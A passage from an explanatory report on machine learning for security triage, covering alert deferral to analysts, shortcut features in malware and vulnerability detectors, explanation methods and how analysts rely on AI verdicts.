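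The data were a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, 1.1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these about equally among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Alves and colleagues varied the alert rate and the relative costs of errors to create six scenarios. In the two shown here, rejecting a legitimate application cost 5.7% as much as accepting a fraudulent one, and the first model wrongly flagged 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. The figures are average costs per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud costing 1.

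| Who decides the alerts | 5% wrongly flagged | 15% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier method, which assigns one case at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced costs by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms cost the least and the alert rate was lower, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the tests. With false alarm costs that low, the models of the analysts did worse than chance at ranking the analysts' decisions by how likely they were to be correct, so the system had little to gain from choosing between analysts.

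The study simulated its analysts with formulas that based their mistakes on the details of each application, and real analysts may be harder to predict. The study supports matching alerts to analysts, but it doesn't measure how many reviews a team could avoid, because it fixed in advance that people would decide about 90% of the alerts.

Alves and colleagues warn against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A classifier trained that way can neglect the cases that usually go to people, and it will do badly on them when no analyst is available. Deferral can also make good analysts look bad, because the best analyst's error rate will rise if the system sends that person the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that the team can compare analysts fairly.

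*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to security alerts. One program assigns each alert a priority, and a second decides whether to accept that priority or refer the alert to an analyst. Unlike DeCCaF's models, the second program keeps learning from analysts' answers through reinforcement learning. The system also stores every answer and applies it to later alerts with matching features. This saves repeated reviews, but an analyst's mistake would carry over to every matching alert.

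Jalalvand and colleagues tested their system on two public datasets of network attacks. On one, they report 37% fewer referrals and 13–16% higher accuracy on critical alerts than the methods they compared it with. On the other, the accuracy gain was 60–67%. The large difference suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the data and on how weak the alternatives are. Benchmark results also can't show how the system would perform in a working SOC.

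Alerts can also expire. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, models a payment that goes through irreversibly if nobody reviews it in time. It lists earlier work in which the number of available reviews, or even analysts' fatigue, changes during the day. An intruder moving through a network must also be stopped quickly, so sending an alert to the back of a long review queue may be less useful than an imperfect automatic response.

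If a team reviews only doubtful cases, it learns the true labels of few others, so confident mistakes, such as those in the top 1% of CADE's distance score, don't appear in its records. The team can estimate how common these mistakes are by reviewing a random sample of the verdicts that the system kept. If analysts check 20 a day for 30 days and find no errors among the 600, the selective risk is probably below about 0.5%. At 5 per review, the check costs 3,000, as much as three missed attacks.

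## Right answers for wrong reasons, and explanations as a check

A team that reviews a random sample of the verdicts its detector kept can find confident mistakes, but not correct verdicts reached for reasons that will fail on the next file. Suppose all the malware in a training set came from one collection, whose curator had added the same short tag to the end of every file, and the detector learned to look for the tag. An analyst who checked its verdicts on that collection would find them all correct, but the detector would miss malware from anywhere else.

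A verdict is right for the wrong reasons when it relies on features that correlate with the label in the available data but have no reliable connection to what makes a file harmful. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, and call a feature like the tag an artefact.

Go and Lee (2018), in *Toward Trustworthy Deep Learning in Security*, found that neural networks for security tasks can easily give the right answer for the wrong reasons. They used a visual explanation method that shades the parts of an input that most affected the answer. Even when the answer was right, the shaded parts could be ones whose meaning does not separate one class from the other. When Go and Lee retrained a network with the same data, settings and procedure, it gave the same answers, but on many samples the shaded parts were significantly different.

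A file can contain several real signs of an attack, so two networks could reach the same verdict for different but equally sound reasons. But the verdict looks the same when the reasons are meaningless. Go and Lee concluded that developers should check what a model bases its decisions on before they deploy it, however accurate it is. Their paper is only three pages long, and it is better evidence that the problem occurs than of how common it is.

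Reliability scores don't reveal the problem either. A test set from the tagged collection contains the same tag, so accuracy on it is high. The detector can also be well calibrated there, since it finds the tag in every malicious file and its confidence matches its accuracy. Several networks trained on the collection will probably all learn the tag and make the same predictions. A tagged file will look typical when compared with the training data, and a second model trained to predict the detector's mistakes will have none to learn from.

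### Shortcuts in domain names and source code

Malware on an infected computer often needs to contact its operator. To make this hard to block, some malware computes thousands of domain names and tries them one by one. Defenders have to block every name, because the operator needs to register only one. Security teams therefore use classifiers to recognise computer-generated names.

In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) rebuilt a leading classifier of this kind, a neural network whose only input is the characters of the name. On a test with equal numbers of generated and harmless names, its accuracy was 99.86% and its false positive rate was 0.26%. They then computed which characters had driven each prediction, grouped similar explanations, and found five biases by reading through the groups.

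One bias involved the prefix "www.", which appeared in 3,382 of the harmless training names and 183 of the generated ones. When Drichel and Meyer added it to 585,907 generated names that the network had correctly detected, the network labelled 434,916 of them, or 74%, as harmless. Other biases came from differences between the two sources of data. The harmless names, which came from failed lookups on a university network, contained seven dots on average, while the generated names contained about one and never more than two.

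In another test by Drichel and Meyer, the network gave correct verdicts for bad reasons. They removed every name generated by the Mirai malware from the training data and then tested the network on those names, which end in .online, .support or .tech. It detected all the .online and .tech names but none of the .support names. The training data no longer contained any .support or .tech names, and the network tended to label names with unfamiliar endings as harmless. The explanations showed that it detected the .tech names because they end in "ch", like names under the Swiss domain .ch, which appeared in 2,063 generated training names but only 51 harmless ones. An analyst who checked only whether the .tech verdicts were correct would have missed this flaw.

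Drichel and Meyer point out that these biases are properties of the training data, and that a domain ending is a valid signal as long as the data stay the same. They object that an attacker can change the ending without losing anything. So in security, whether a reason is bad depends partly on what an attacker would lose by removing the feature. Performance fell considerably when they removed the biases, so part of the original accuracy had come from those biases. They recovered the detection rate with a system that also uses information about the network in which the domain name appeared.

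Source code has similar shortcuts. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) tested classifiers that label a function as vulnerable, meaning that it contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. A simple classifier scored highly using only word counts, which don't show what the code does. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a larger model bases its predictions on the flaws themselves.

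*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) lists spurious correlations among the field's common pitfalls. It attributes them to causes such as biased sampling and confounding, where a third factor affects both the feature and the label. No general test finds these correlations, because which features are irrelevant depends on the task. The paper recommends explanation techniques, which trace a prediction to individual features so that someone who knows the task can judge whether those features are relevant.

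### Computing an explanation for one prediction

An explanation in this sense is a list of numbers, one for each input feature. A positive number means the feature counted towards the verdict, a negative number means it counted against the verdict, and a number near zero means it hardly mattered.

Consider an imaginary detector for Android apps that uses three yes/no features. It computes

z = −2 + 3a + 1.5b − c

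and converts z to a score with the logistic function. Here *a* is 1 if the app asks for permission to send text messages, *b* is 1 if it looks up the country of the SIM card, and *c* is 1 if it declares that it needs a touchscreen. An app with all three features has a z of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, so the detector labels it malicious. Anyone can read the importance of each feature from this formula. A deep network has no such formula to read, because each feature passes through several layers and mixes with the others.

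The gradient method works on both. It measures how steeply the score would rise if the value of one feature increased slightly:

r_i = ∂y/∂x_i.

Software calculates these slopes by working backwards from the score through the layers to the input. In the example, each feature's slope is its weight times 0.82 × 0.18, which gives 0.45 for the text-message permission.

Slopes can mislead when the score is close to 1. If other signs of malware raised z to 6, the score would be 0.998 and the slope for the text-message permission would fall to 0.007, although its weight would still be 3. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline x′, usually an input of all zeros, and moving to the real input in a straight line. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies each average by the change in the feature:

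r_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

An app with none of the three features scores 0.12, and the example app scores 0.82. Integrated Gradients divides the 0.70 difference among the features.

Both of these methods need access to the network's weights. A local surrogate needs only its answers, so a security team can use one on a product whose inner workings it can't see. It takes four steps:

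1. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some randomly chosen features set to zero.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score from the features that remain in each copy.
4. Use the coefficients of that formula as the explanation.

With three features, only eight different copies are possible, and a linear formula fitted to all eight gives the last column of this table.

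| Feature of the app | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to send text messages | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Looks up the SIM card's country | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Declares a touchscreen | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The three methods give the same order here because the detector is so simple. A real detector may have thousands of features, so a surrogate can use only a tiny fraction of the possible copies.

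LIME, a widely used surrogate method, fits one linear formula and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, developed a version for security software. Code and logs are sequences, in which one instruction often matters only because of the next, and a single linear formula treats them as independent. LEMNA instead combines K linear formulas in a weighted sum,

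f(x) = Σ_j π_j (β_j · x + ε_j),

where π_j is the weight of formula j, β_j holds its coefficients and ε_j is random noise. It also adds a penalty when neighbouring features get very different coefficients, which makes it mark whole stretches of code instead of scattered instructions. In tests on a malware classifier and on a program that locates where functions begin in compiled code, its developers report much higher fidelity than existing methods.

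### What the analyst does with it

According to the explanation, the permission to send text messages raised the score most. The FakeInstaller family of Android malware needs this permission because it makes money by secretly sending texts to premium-rate numbers. The lookup of the SIM card's country might help such malware choose a number that works where the victim lives.

Now suppose a second app also scores 0.82, but its explanation lists an old version of a build tool and an unused font file, both common in the training malware. Neither is harmful, and the malware's author could replace both in a few minutes without losing any function. The app may still be malicious, but the detector's verdict provides little evidence of it, so the analyst should investigate as if the score were much lower. The team should also check how many past detections depended on the build tool, since the next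 version of the malware may use a newer one.

### Six explanation methods on four detectors

This procedure fails if the explanation lists the wrong features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six methods. Three of them need the network's weights: the gradient method, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the score backwards through the layers, keeping the total the same at each one. The other three, LIME, LEMNA and SHAP, are surrogates. SHAP weights the altered copies so that the coefficients become Shapley values, a game-theory concept for dividing a payout fairly among players.

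Warnecke and colleagues applied six explanation methods to two detectors of Android malware, one of malicious PDF files and one of vulnerable source code, VulDeePecker. The methods often disagreed. On VulDeePecker, each produced a different set of ten most important features. A team therefore needs a way to choose between methods, and Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for doing so.

Descriptive accuracy measures whether the listed features drove the verdict. The tester removes the top features and runs the detector again. If the explanation is good, the score should fall quickly. In the earlier example, removing the text-message permission lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.18. If an explanation wrongly ranked the SIM lookup first, removing that feature would lower the score only to 0.50. Sparsity measures whether the explanation picks out few enough features for a person to examine.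 For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 features as clearly relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048.

The other four criteria matter especially in security. A method is complete if it gives a usable explanation for every input, stable if it gives the same one each time, efficient if it doesn't delay the analyst, and robust if an attacker can't separate the explanation from the verdict. The table shows averages over the four detectors for the criteria with numerical results.

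| Method | Score remaining as top features are removed (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.29 | 180 |
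| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

LEMNA did worse than LIME on every measure in the table, even though it was designed for security and its developers had reported favorable results. Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or LRP for teams with access to the neural network, and LIME for those without.

The surrogates are unstable because they use random copies. Rerunning a surrogate on the same verdict reproduced, on average, fewer than half of the top features. On the Android detector that reads raw instructions, the overlap was 4% or less, so an analyst who ran the explanation twice would get two almost entirely different lists.

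Surrogates also often fail on benign verdicts, which include any missed malware. They work only if some altered copies of an app receive the opposite verdict. Removing a few features can make a malicious app look harmless, but rarely the reverse. On the other Android detector, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies change label. SHAP's explanation for one of these benign apps was all zeros.

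The other three methods are perfectly stable only in the sense that the same network and file always give the same explanation, because the methods perform a fixed calculation. Go and Lee's retrained network shows that the explanation can still change when the team updates the detector. Similarly, when Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to imitate two of their detectors, the imitations shared about 70% of the top ten features with the original Android detector and about 55% with the PDF detector. An analyst who has checked the reasons behind last month's verdicts should therefore check again after retraining.

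All four detectors used artefacts, even though the PDF detector was 99.4% accurate. Its score depended partly on how many US letter-sized boxes a document contained, and heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript can do damage, so it is better evidence than paper size, but an attacker could evade the detector by hiding the script or leaving it out. One Android detector treated the combination of a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet access as a sign of a harmless app, though malware has these too. The features behind its malicious verdicts were often sound evidence, and included the permission to send text messages.

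### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it lists the features that drove the verdict, and persuasive if a reader accepts the features it lists as good reasons. Warnecke and colleagues give an example in which an explanation could have one of these properties without the other. A short program copies 100 characters into a space reserved for 50, a flaw called a buffer overflow, and VulDeePecker flags the code. LIME highlights the command that copies the text. Integrated Gradients highlights an earlier command that fills the source text with the letter C, but LIME counts that command as evidence against a flaw.

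LIME's explanation points to the dangerous line, which would make it more convincing to a programmer, but the network's prediction may depend on something else. The two methods did about equally well on VulDeePecker when the researchers removed the top features (0.571 for LIME and 0.574 for Integrated Gradients), so these averages don't show which explanation to believe here. An analyst can find out by blanking out each command in this program and seeing which change lowers the score more.

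Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of comparison in *SoK*, a systematic study of explanation methods in security, testing eight methods on system logs, PDF malware and manipulated images. They measured fidelity as the correlation between the importance a method gave to features and the drop in the network's score when they changed those features. The correlation was 0.78 for Integrated Gradients, 0.22 for LIME, 0.17 for SHAP and 0.11 for the simple gradient.

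The stability results depend on the measure. Explanations from Integrated Gradients changed least after a slight change to the input. But on a measure that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output, Integrated Gradients was among the worst and the simple gradient was the best. A claim that a method is stable therefore means little unless it specifies what stayed the same and what varied.

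Bhusal and colleagues also describe earlier findings that undermine some explanation methods. Some methods list similar features whichever class the network chooses. Others gave almost the same explanation after researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers. An explanation that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't be describing what the trained network learned, however reasonable it seems. Bhusal and colleagues' own results on this test are hard to interpret because they measure the correlation between the explanations before and after the change and count high values as good, when high values should be a bad sign.

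They also interviewed four experts, who found the explanations of limited use for real tasks. One, with more than ten years' experience, said of the PDF detector that they would use only the explanations that ranked the average position of images first. An expert who does this is choosing explanations that agree with what they already believe. If the network does depend on paper size, an expert who rejects every explanation that mentions paper size will discard the evidence of the fault.

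A similar problem may have affected the study's own conclusions. Occlusion, a method that replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the score, did well on fidelity (0.68) but mostly listed features such as the creation date and the number of letter-sized boxes. Bhusal and colleagues treat this as a poor explanation that scored well on numerical measures. But Warnecke and colleagues, using the same kind of data, had also found the time zone of the creation date and the letter-sized boxes among the features behind PDF verdicts. The explanation may have accurately described a network that relied on the wrong features.

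### Checking vulnerability predictions automatically

Analysts don't have time to examine every explanation. *UntrustVul* (Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the check for programs that look for vulnerable code. It treats a prediction as untrustworthy if the program correctly flags a vulnerable function but highlights lines unrelated to the flaw.

One example is an 11-line function that writes data to a file without checking whether the file name redirects to another file. A detector called LineVul labelled it vulnerable with 99% confidence. But line 7, which opens the file, contributed only 8% to the prediction. Lines 4 and 5, which print an error message in a branch that never reaches line 7, contributed 45%. A developer guided by these percentages might repair the wrong lines and leave the flaw in place.

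UntrustVul examines such a prediction in three steps:

1. It maps which lines affect others, either by passing on data or by deciding whether another line runs.
2. Three classifiers trained on lines from past vulnerabilities vote on whether each highlighted line looks harmless by itself.
3. For each harmless-looking line, it searches for a chain of effects leading to a highlighted line that does not look harmless. It adds the contributions of the two lines and divides by the length of the chain, and the prediction's score is the sum of these results.

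In the example, only line 7 looks suspicious. Line 3, which chooses between the two branches, affects line 7 directly and adds (0.06 + 0.08)/1 = 0.14 to the score. Line 1, which receives the data, affects line 7 through line 3 and adds (0.13 + 0.08)/2 = 0.105. The other harmless-looking lines have no effect on line 7 and add nothing. The total is about 0.25. If line 3 had contributed 40% and line 7 50%, line 3 alone would have added 0.90. A low score marks the prediction as untrustworthy.

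To test this, Nguyen Tung and colleagues had to determine which predictions were untrustworthy, so they compared the highlighted lines with the lines that developers had changed or deleted to fix the flaw. They divided the number of lines in both sets by the number in at least one, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if the result was 0.5 or less. This test is strict, since a prediction can fail it and still lead a developer to the right place. For example, if a detector highlights five lines and the fix changed only one of them, the result is 0.2. Fixes can also include unrelated cleanup, which the researchers tried to filter out.

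The UntrustVul paper reports F1 scores between 82% and 94% on 155,000 predictions from four detectors, but the scores in its main results range from 78% to 92%, and its prediction counts add up to about 110,000. By the paper's count, untrustworthy predictions made up between 64% and 93% of the correct detections, depending on the detector and the dataset. They were so common that a program that called every prediction untrustworthy would get a higher F1 than UntrustVul in ten of the twelve combinations. Where 93% were untrustworthy, for example, it would score 96%, while UntrustVul scored 82%.

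Unlike such a program, UntrustVul can distinguish between the two kinds of prediction. Given one trustworthy and one untrustworthy prediction picked at random, it ranks them correctly 70% to 88% of the time. The detectors' own confidence scores usually did much worse, ranking the pair correctly less than half the time in nine of the twelve combinations. This is direct evidence that high confidence doesn't mean a prediction was made for good reasons.

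The high base rate of untrustworthy predictions still limits what a developer can conclude when a prediction passes the check. With LineVul on the main dataset, UntrustVul caught 77% of the untrustworthy predictions and passed 83% of the trustworthy ones. Of 1,000 correct detections, 810 were untrustworthy. At those rates, UntrustVul would pass about 344 of the 1,000, and only 158 of those would be trustworthy. Passing the check raises the chance that a correct detection is trustworthy from 19% to about 46%.

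The check also depends on the accuracy of the explanation. For two of the four detectors, UntrustVul took the highlighted lines from attention weights, numbers inside the network that control how much each word affects the processing of others. Bhusal and colleagues warn that attention weights lack faithfulness and stability as explanations. A low score may therefore mean that the wrong lines were highlighted, even though the model had good grounds for its prediction.

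Developers can also use the flagged lines to improve a detector. Nguyen Tung and colleagues inserted irrelevant lines into training examples as code that never runs, so that the network would learn to ignore them. One network's F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.41 on functions from the dataset used for training, and from 0.28 to 0.36 and 0.09 to 0.15 on two other datasets. The relative gains were larger on the unfamiliar code, as one would expect if the original network had depended on artefacts of its training data, but an F1 of 0.15 is still very low.

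### Sensible explanations for wrong verdicts

UntrustVul's tests leave out false alarms, but a wrong verdict can come with a sensible explanation. A harmless messaging app also requests permission to send text messages, may look up the SIM card's country to format phone numbers, and declares a touchscreen. The imaginary detector would give it the same 0.82 score as the malware, and any method that depends only on the features and the network would explain both scores the same way. An analyst who accepted every alarm with a plausible explanation would accept this false alarm.

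An attacker can also deliberately produce a sensible explanation. Warnecke and colleagues describe attacks that change an input so that the network misclassifies it while the explanation stays almost the same, and others that change the explanation but not the prediction. Most of this work used images, where tiny changes to many pixels go unnoticed. The same attacks are harder on programs, because many features are either present or absent and a careless change can stop the program from working. Warnecke and colleagues nevertheless rated none of the six explanation methods as robust.

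A bad explanation is stronger evidence against a verdict than a good one is for it. If a faithful explanation shows that an alarm depended on a build tool, the analyst knows that the detector has found nothing harmful. If the alarm depended on a dangerous permission, the app may still be harmless, because harmless apps use such permissions too.

Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to test whether explanations match a file's recorded behaviours better when the verdict is correct than when it is wrong. They would translate the top features behind each verdict into documented malware behaviours and calculate how well these match the behaviours already recorded for the file. They have published the procedure but no results, and they state that a match would show only that an explanation is plausible.

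Until such results exist, the analyst can use the explanation to decide what to examine next. If the app asks to send text messages, they can install it on an isolated phone and check whether it sends any without the user's knowledge, and to which numbers. The messaging app would send a text only when the user pressed send.

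## How analysts respond to confidence scores, verdicts and explanations

Explanations and reliability scores can show analysts what to examine next, but they help only if analysts then examine it. They are useful to the extent that they lead analysts to accept more correct verdicts and override more wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

### Agreement and appropriate reliance

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it when it would help. Many researchers now call these over-reliance and under-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarizes this research, notes that false alarms often cause disuse.

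Suppose two analysts, Carla and Dev, each review 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Overriding a verdict means giving the file the opposite label.

| | Analyst accepts | Analyst overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right (90) | Appropriate reliance: Carla 88, Dev 81 | Under-reliance: Carla 2, Dev 9 |
| Verdict is wrong (10) | Over-reliance: Carla 2, Dev 9 | Appropriate reliance: Carla 8, Dev 1 |

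Both analysts agree with the machine 90 times, but Carla makes 96 correct decisions and Dev makes 82, eight fewer than if he had accepted every verdict. Dev overrides one in ten of the correct verdicts and one in ten of the wrong ones, so his overrides are unrelated to the machine's errors. A manager who tracked only agreement would rate the two analysts equally. To fill in the bottom row, the team needs the true labels for verdicts that analysts accepted and nobody questioned later.

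Lee and See argued in *Trust in Automation* (2004) that reliance depends on how well people's trust matches what the machine can do. They distinguished calibration, which is whether the overall level of trust is right, from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in the machine's ability. If a detector is 90% accurate and an analyst puts 90% trust in every verdict, that trust is calibrated but has poor resolution.

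The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads to errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem the machine did not flag. Accepting one wrong verdict doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful analyst will also accept a wrong verdict if the evidence favours it. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare people who saw the verdict with people who judged the same input without it.

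### The Microsoft phishing trial

Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts the emails employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how analysts respond to it. Bono works for Microsoft, but the 167 professional analysts in the trial came from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails from screenshots, the message text and lists of links.

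Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The 52 people in the control group got their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group first got the emails that the agent had classified as malicious, saw every verdict and could open a short explanation. The 59 in the "blind" group got their emails in the same order as the aware group, but with no verdicts, explanations or mention of the agent.

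The agent had judged all 93 emails in the source collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing some verdicts and replacing their explanations with ones that fitted the new verdict. For example, a malicious email imitating Microsoft 365 got the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one malicious email with a benign verdict and one harmless email with a malicious verdict. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign ones were correct, which matched the queues exactly.

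| Emails in each queue | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 malicious, correct verdict | 18% | 12% | No |
| 19 harmless, correct verdict | 35% | 14% | Yes |
| 1 malicious, planted benign verdict | 17% | 46% | Yes |
| 1 harmless, planted malicious verdict | 48% | 54% | No |

The third row means that about 26 of 56 aware analysts missed the planted attack, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group. The difference is 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 46 points.

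Bono concludes from the last row that analysts did not accept malicious verdicts without checking them. The aware group also spent 53% more time than the control group on each malicious email, which supports this conclusion. But each person saw only one malicious email, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 13 percentage points fewer errors to 24 points more, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

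Following the agent reduced errors overall. When each row is weighted by its number of emails, the control group made about 8.0 errors per queue and the aware group about 4.1. Almost all of this reduction was in errors on harmless emails. Both groups missed about 0.9 attacks per queue, but they missed different attacks. The agent had also missed about a fifth of the attacks that the control group missed, and about half of those that the aware group missed.

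Some of this deference was reasonable. The analysts' pay depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. When the agent called an email benign, there was a 5% chance that it was malicious, so an analyst who knew only the verdict could expect 0.95 points for accepting it and 0.2 for rejecting it. Rejection was justified only if the analyst's own examination raised the chance of an attack above 20%.

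A standard measure from psychology, d′, helps separate caution from a failure to notice evidence. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Among the emails that the agent called benign, the control group caught 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails, for a d′ of about 1.3. The aware group caught 54% and wrongly flagged 14%, for a d′ of about 1.2. On this rough estimate, the aware analysts could distinguish attacks from harmless emails almost as well as the control group, but they wanted much stronger evidence before contradicting the agent.

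The trial can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of its explanation or the order of the queue. The aware group saw the planted benign verdict only after all five malicious ones, while the control group could see the same email at any point in the queue. Bono's breakdown by type of verdict omits the blind group, which could have helped to isolate the effect of order.

### Whether to review benign verdicts

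Bono concludes that a team may as well close emails without review when the agent's verdict is benign, since analysts mostly agree with that verdict anyway and reviewing takes time. The product already does this. He estimates that such a team would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per analyst minute as one without the agent. If 20% of emails were malicious and the agent performed as it did in the queues, the ratio would be 3.1. Between 78% and 87% of the gain comes from not reviewing the emails with benign verdicts. No group worked this way in the trial, so he calculated these figures by combining the analysts' results on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

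But the same data also show that reviewers catch some of the attacks an agent misses, even when they see its benign verdicts. If the agent performed as it did in the queues, it would mark 20 out of 100 attacks as benign. Reviewers would catch about 11 of those 20 if they saw the verdicts and about 17 if they didn't. If the team closed the emails unread, it would catch none of them.

Review can therefore be worthwhile even when the verdict influences the reviewer. With the costs used earlier for referrals (1,000 for a missed attack, 50 for a wrongly quarantined item and 5 for a review), checking 20 benign verdicts would cost 100 in time and about 133 in new false alarms, but would prevent an expected loss of 540. The benefit shrinks as the agent misses fewer attacks or as attacks become rarer, until skipping the review is the better choice.

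An analyst's agreement with a benign verdict is also weaker evidence than it looks. If reviewers judged the emails without seeing the agent's verdict, 3.4% of all attacks (20% × 17%) would get past both the agent and the reviewer, compared with 9.2% when they see it. A team that counts the two opinions as independent checks will overestimate its protection against missed attacks, the most damaging kind of error. Ndichu and colleagues conclude from their survey of the field that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work.

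A team could automatically close most alerts that the agent labels benign and have analysts judge a random sample of those alerts with the agent's verdict hidden. This would keep most of the time savings and give an independent estimate of how many attacks the agent misses.

### Displayed confidence

The trial gave analysts one accuracy figure for each type of verdict, so they couldn't tell which benign verdict was the weakest. A reliability score for each email could have helped, but the evidence that people use such scores well is mixed.

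*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Also getting an explanation made no difference to their confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI help, displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer.

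*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability and a recommendation that takes into account how bad each kind of error is. If a missed attack counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the display recommends escalating any alert whose probability of being malicious is at least 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. It also recommends escalating alerts with probabilities close to 50%, which is redundant here because they are already above the 9% threshold.

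They tested the idea only in simulation, with no human participants. Their "misaligned" analyst is a rule that escalates alerts whose uncalibrated score is at least 0.7, and their "aligned" analyst always follows the recommendation. With one of the two detectors, the misaligned analyst missed 27,509 attacks and raised 7,681 false alarms, while the aligned analyst missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. A team could get the same result without an analyst or display by lowering the detector's threshold. It is not yet known whether real analysts would follow the display. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners to find out, but have not run it.

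### Explanations and joint decisions

It has proved difficult for a person with AI help to do better than either alone, though this should be possible if people and machines make different mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, presumably because such people are better at judging when to override it.

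Explanations don't reliably improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI's predictions more often when they came with neutral explanations, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy.

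The task seems to matter. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people visual puzzles and gave 80 others logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each person answered ten questions, and in every group with AI help, the AI was right on six of them. In the table, accuracy is the average of the other two columns, weighted six to four.

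| Task and form of help | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
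| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, the differences between forms of help were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, the group given AI-written explanations did significantly better than groups given any other form of help, and it was the only group to score higher than the AI's own 60%. Its members still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people.

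In a separate experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answers to the puzzles, then its explanations. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the answers, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanations. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanations. An analyst who feels surer after reading an explanation may therefore be no more likely to be right.

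Few experiments have tested explanations on security tasks. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested four explanation styles on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Participants were right on 65% of alerts with a confidence display, 71% with a written reason, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written reason. A counterfactual describes a change to the alert that would have changed the recommendation. Counterfactuals took the longest, and participants found them the most demanding.

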